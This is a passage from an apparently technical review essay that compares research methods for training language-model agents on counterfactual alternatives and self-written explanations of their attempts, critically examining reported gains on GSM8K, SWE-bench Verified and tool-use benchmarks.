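The gains on the GSM8K maths problems were small. Llama-3.2-1B improved from 33.1 to 35.8 percent with two alternatives per problem, and Qwen2-0.5B from 8.4 to 10.8. Two larger models improved by 0.2 points. The abstract reports gains of 6.7 to 12.4 points, which none of the results tables support. The lower figure might be a relative gain mistaken for percentage points, since one 2.25-point gain was 6.8 percent of the model's starting score.

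It is also unclear whether the counterfactuals caused even the small gains. In one place Parab describes the baseline as the same training without the critiques, and in another as ordinary prompting without reinforcement learning. If the second description is right, rewarding correct answers might have produced the improvement without any "what if" questions.

Parab also measured how often at least one alternative identified the first wrong step. This happened 58 percent of the time with one alternative per problem, 74 percent with two and 69 percent with three. If two alternatives each had an independent 58 percent chance, at least one would succeed 82 percent of the time (1 − 0.42²), so the increase to 74 percent is not evidence that the questions improved. The drop to 69 percent with three suggests that they got worse.

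Parab found that some alternatives went beyond correcting arithmetic, either revising an assumption about units or constraints or setting up a different equation. An alternative could also correct an error the model never made, or change the problem itself. The penalty for incoherence mainly catches crude faults, such as a missing final answer. A model that reaches the right number after a false diagnosis still gets the full reward.

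### Training an agent to explain its attempts

Light and colleagues let the agent write more freely. Qwen3.5-4B attempts a software problem and then writes four short accounts of the attempt. The researchers train the model to predict the text of those accounts, but not the actions it took. In later attempts, the model doesn't see the accounts or write new ones, so the accounts can only help by changing its weights.

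After 20 rounds of training on 767 problems, the model solved 49.2 percent of SWE-bench Verified, a separate set of 500 real software problems, up from 44.2 percent. Light and colleagues also trained the model in several other ways.

| What the model trained on | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| No further training | 44.2% |
| Successful retries that followed a reflection | 45.6% |
| Critiques written by another model, GPT-6 Luna | 46.0% |
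| Its own attempts, right or wrong | 47.0% |
| Its own explanations, collected before training | 48.0% |
| Rewards for successful attempts (GRPO) | 48.0% |
| Its own explanations, updated during training | 49.2% |

The fairest comparison is between the fourth and fifth rows, because both methods used two attempts by the original model at each training problem. Training the model to imitate those attempts, including the failures, raised its score by 2.8 points, while training it to explain them raised the score by 3.8. The difference is five problems out of 500, which could easily be chance. Training on explanations seems to work, but any further training on the model's own text about such problems might give much of the same benefit.

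Feedback from the final tests doesn't explain the gain either. When the researchers left the verdict out of the explanation prompt, the trained model still solved 246 of the 500 problems. However, the agent could still see the results of any tests it had run during the attempt.

Light and colleagues also report that the method taught the model to solve problems it had failed in all 64 attempts. Its success rates on two such problems reached 1.75 and 3.29 percent. But a model with a constant success rate of 1.75 percent would fail 64 times in a row about a third of the time, so the model might already have been able to solve the first problem. More convincingly, its success rate rose to about 12 percent on a problem it had solved twice in 64 attempts.

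The experiment that came closest to testing the counterfactuals themselves doubled the training weight on some parts of the explanations. Extra weight on corrections raised the solve rate on 64 of the training problems from 50.6 to 54.4 percent. Extra weight on evidence or general lessons helped almost as much. Each gain was less than twice its standard error, so these results are only suggestive.

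Changing the wording of the request had a clearer effect on behaviour. In one version, the agent had to identify work it could have avoided after a successful attempt. The model trained on these accounts took 41 turns per problem, compared with 47 for the model trained on the usual ones. It solved 58.4 percent of the problems, while the other model solved 61.6 percent, but this difference could be chance with 320 attempts in each group. Training on alternatives about speed seems to have made the agent faster, but there is no sign that it made the agent more accurate.

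One published account shows the strengths and limits of this approach. The agent had renamed a parameter that clashed with a database column, but only in one of the two functions that used it. Afterwards it wrote that it should have renamed the parameter in both. This counterfactual is specific and almost certainly true, although the name of the failed test nearly revealed the answer. The agent then tied the lesson mainly to that one software library, although it could have drawn the more general lesson that it should look for the same fault elsewhere in any program.

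The prompt would have let the model question its whole reading of the task, but nobody checks whether its explanation is true before the model trains on it. Light and colleagues warn that agents could "reinforce plausible but mistaken explanations". *Counterfactual Distillation* (2026) has a narrower training target, a single decision. The model first chooses a new action with a written lesson in view, then learns to choose that action without the lesson. The lesson itself can be about anything.

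### Repairing a step, starting over or listening to the user

Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Reflex*, produce alternatives at several depths and run all of them. They built 557 simulated environments in which tools sometimes fail, for example by timing out, and had nine models attempt the same tasks. By comparing successful runs with failed ones, an analysis model wrote 1,170 short lessons, each linking a bad pattern to a correction. The researchers used the lessons to create three kinds of training example for Qwen3-8B:

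- **Local repair:** they restore the run to the point just before the first wrong turn, and the model continues with the lesson in view.
- **Global recovery:** they reset the environment, and the model starts the whole task again with the lesson.
- **User correction:** a simulated user turns the lesson into an ordinary message, such as a correction of the agent's plan, and the model continues from there.

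They keep an example only if the new run completes the task. In the first two cases, they delete the lesson from the prompt so that the model learns to act on it without being given it. They leave the user's message in, since a real agent would see it too. A final stage of reinforcement learning mixes normal runs with runs in which tools fail.

Global recovery is the most relevant to deep errors. Dong and colleagues added it because many failures begin with a bad initial plan, which an agent can't fix by retrying one tool. The customer-records agent could start over and sort by date first. User correction can address even deeper errors, because the user could explain that "most recent" refers to the update date. But then the user has supplied the alternative, so the agent learns to accept a correction rather than find one itself.

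There is no matching run without the lesson, so some repairs probably succeeded by luck. This matters less for training than for diagnosis, since a lucky success is still a reasonable example to imitate. The model could learn to do the right thing from a lesson that misidentified the problem.

The trained model averaged 58.6 on five tool-use benchmarks, higher than earlier methods achieved with models of a similar size. This score alone doesn't isolate the effect of better alternatives, because the training also included ordinary successful runs and reinforcement learning with outside feedback. Since the researchers deliberately made tools fail, the model probably had more practice recovering from faulty tools than noticing that it had misread a request.

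### The trade-off between checking and depth

In general, the more an alternative is allowed to change, the less these methods do to confirm that it identifies the real error.

| Method | What the alternative can change | How the researchers check it |
|---|---|---|
| Pu and colleagues | One part of one action | Run it and compare it with the original action |
| Parab | A step or assumption in a written solution | Compare the final answer with the correct one |
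| Dong and colleagues, local repair | Everything from the first wrong turn onwards | See whether the new run succeeds |
| Dong and colleagues, global recovery | The whole plan | See whether the new run succeeds |
| Light and colleagues | Anything the agent can put into words | No check |

An agent can easily check a small edit because everything else stays the same, including the standard of success. But if the agent has misunderstood the task, any tests it wrote to judge success may contain the same misunderstanding. To check a different interpretation of the task, it needs something that doesn't depend on its own, such as the user, the original specification or a hidden test.

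With such a standard, researchers can also test deep alternatives. Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026), in *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, study an agent that controls a wireless network according to a user's instructions. Their method estimates what would have happened if the user had phrased the request differently, giving a set of possible outcomes that contains the true one with high probability. The method works because they can model how the user, the agent and the network interact. The guarantee covers only what the network would have done, not whether the other request was closer to what the user wanted.

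Researchers could also test free-form lessons the way Pu and colleagues tested small edits. After the agent writes "check what 'most recent' refers to", they could give it new requests where the phrase means the latest update, and similar ones where it means the last item in a list. If the lesson helps with the first kind and does no harm on the second, the agent has probably learned to read requests more carefully. If the agent now sorts everything by date, it has only adopted a different fixed interpretation of the phrase.
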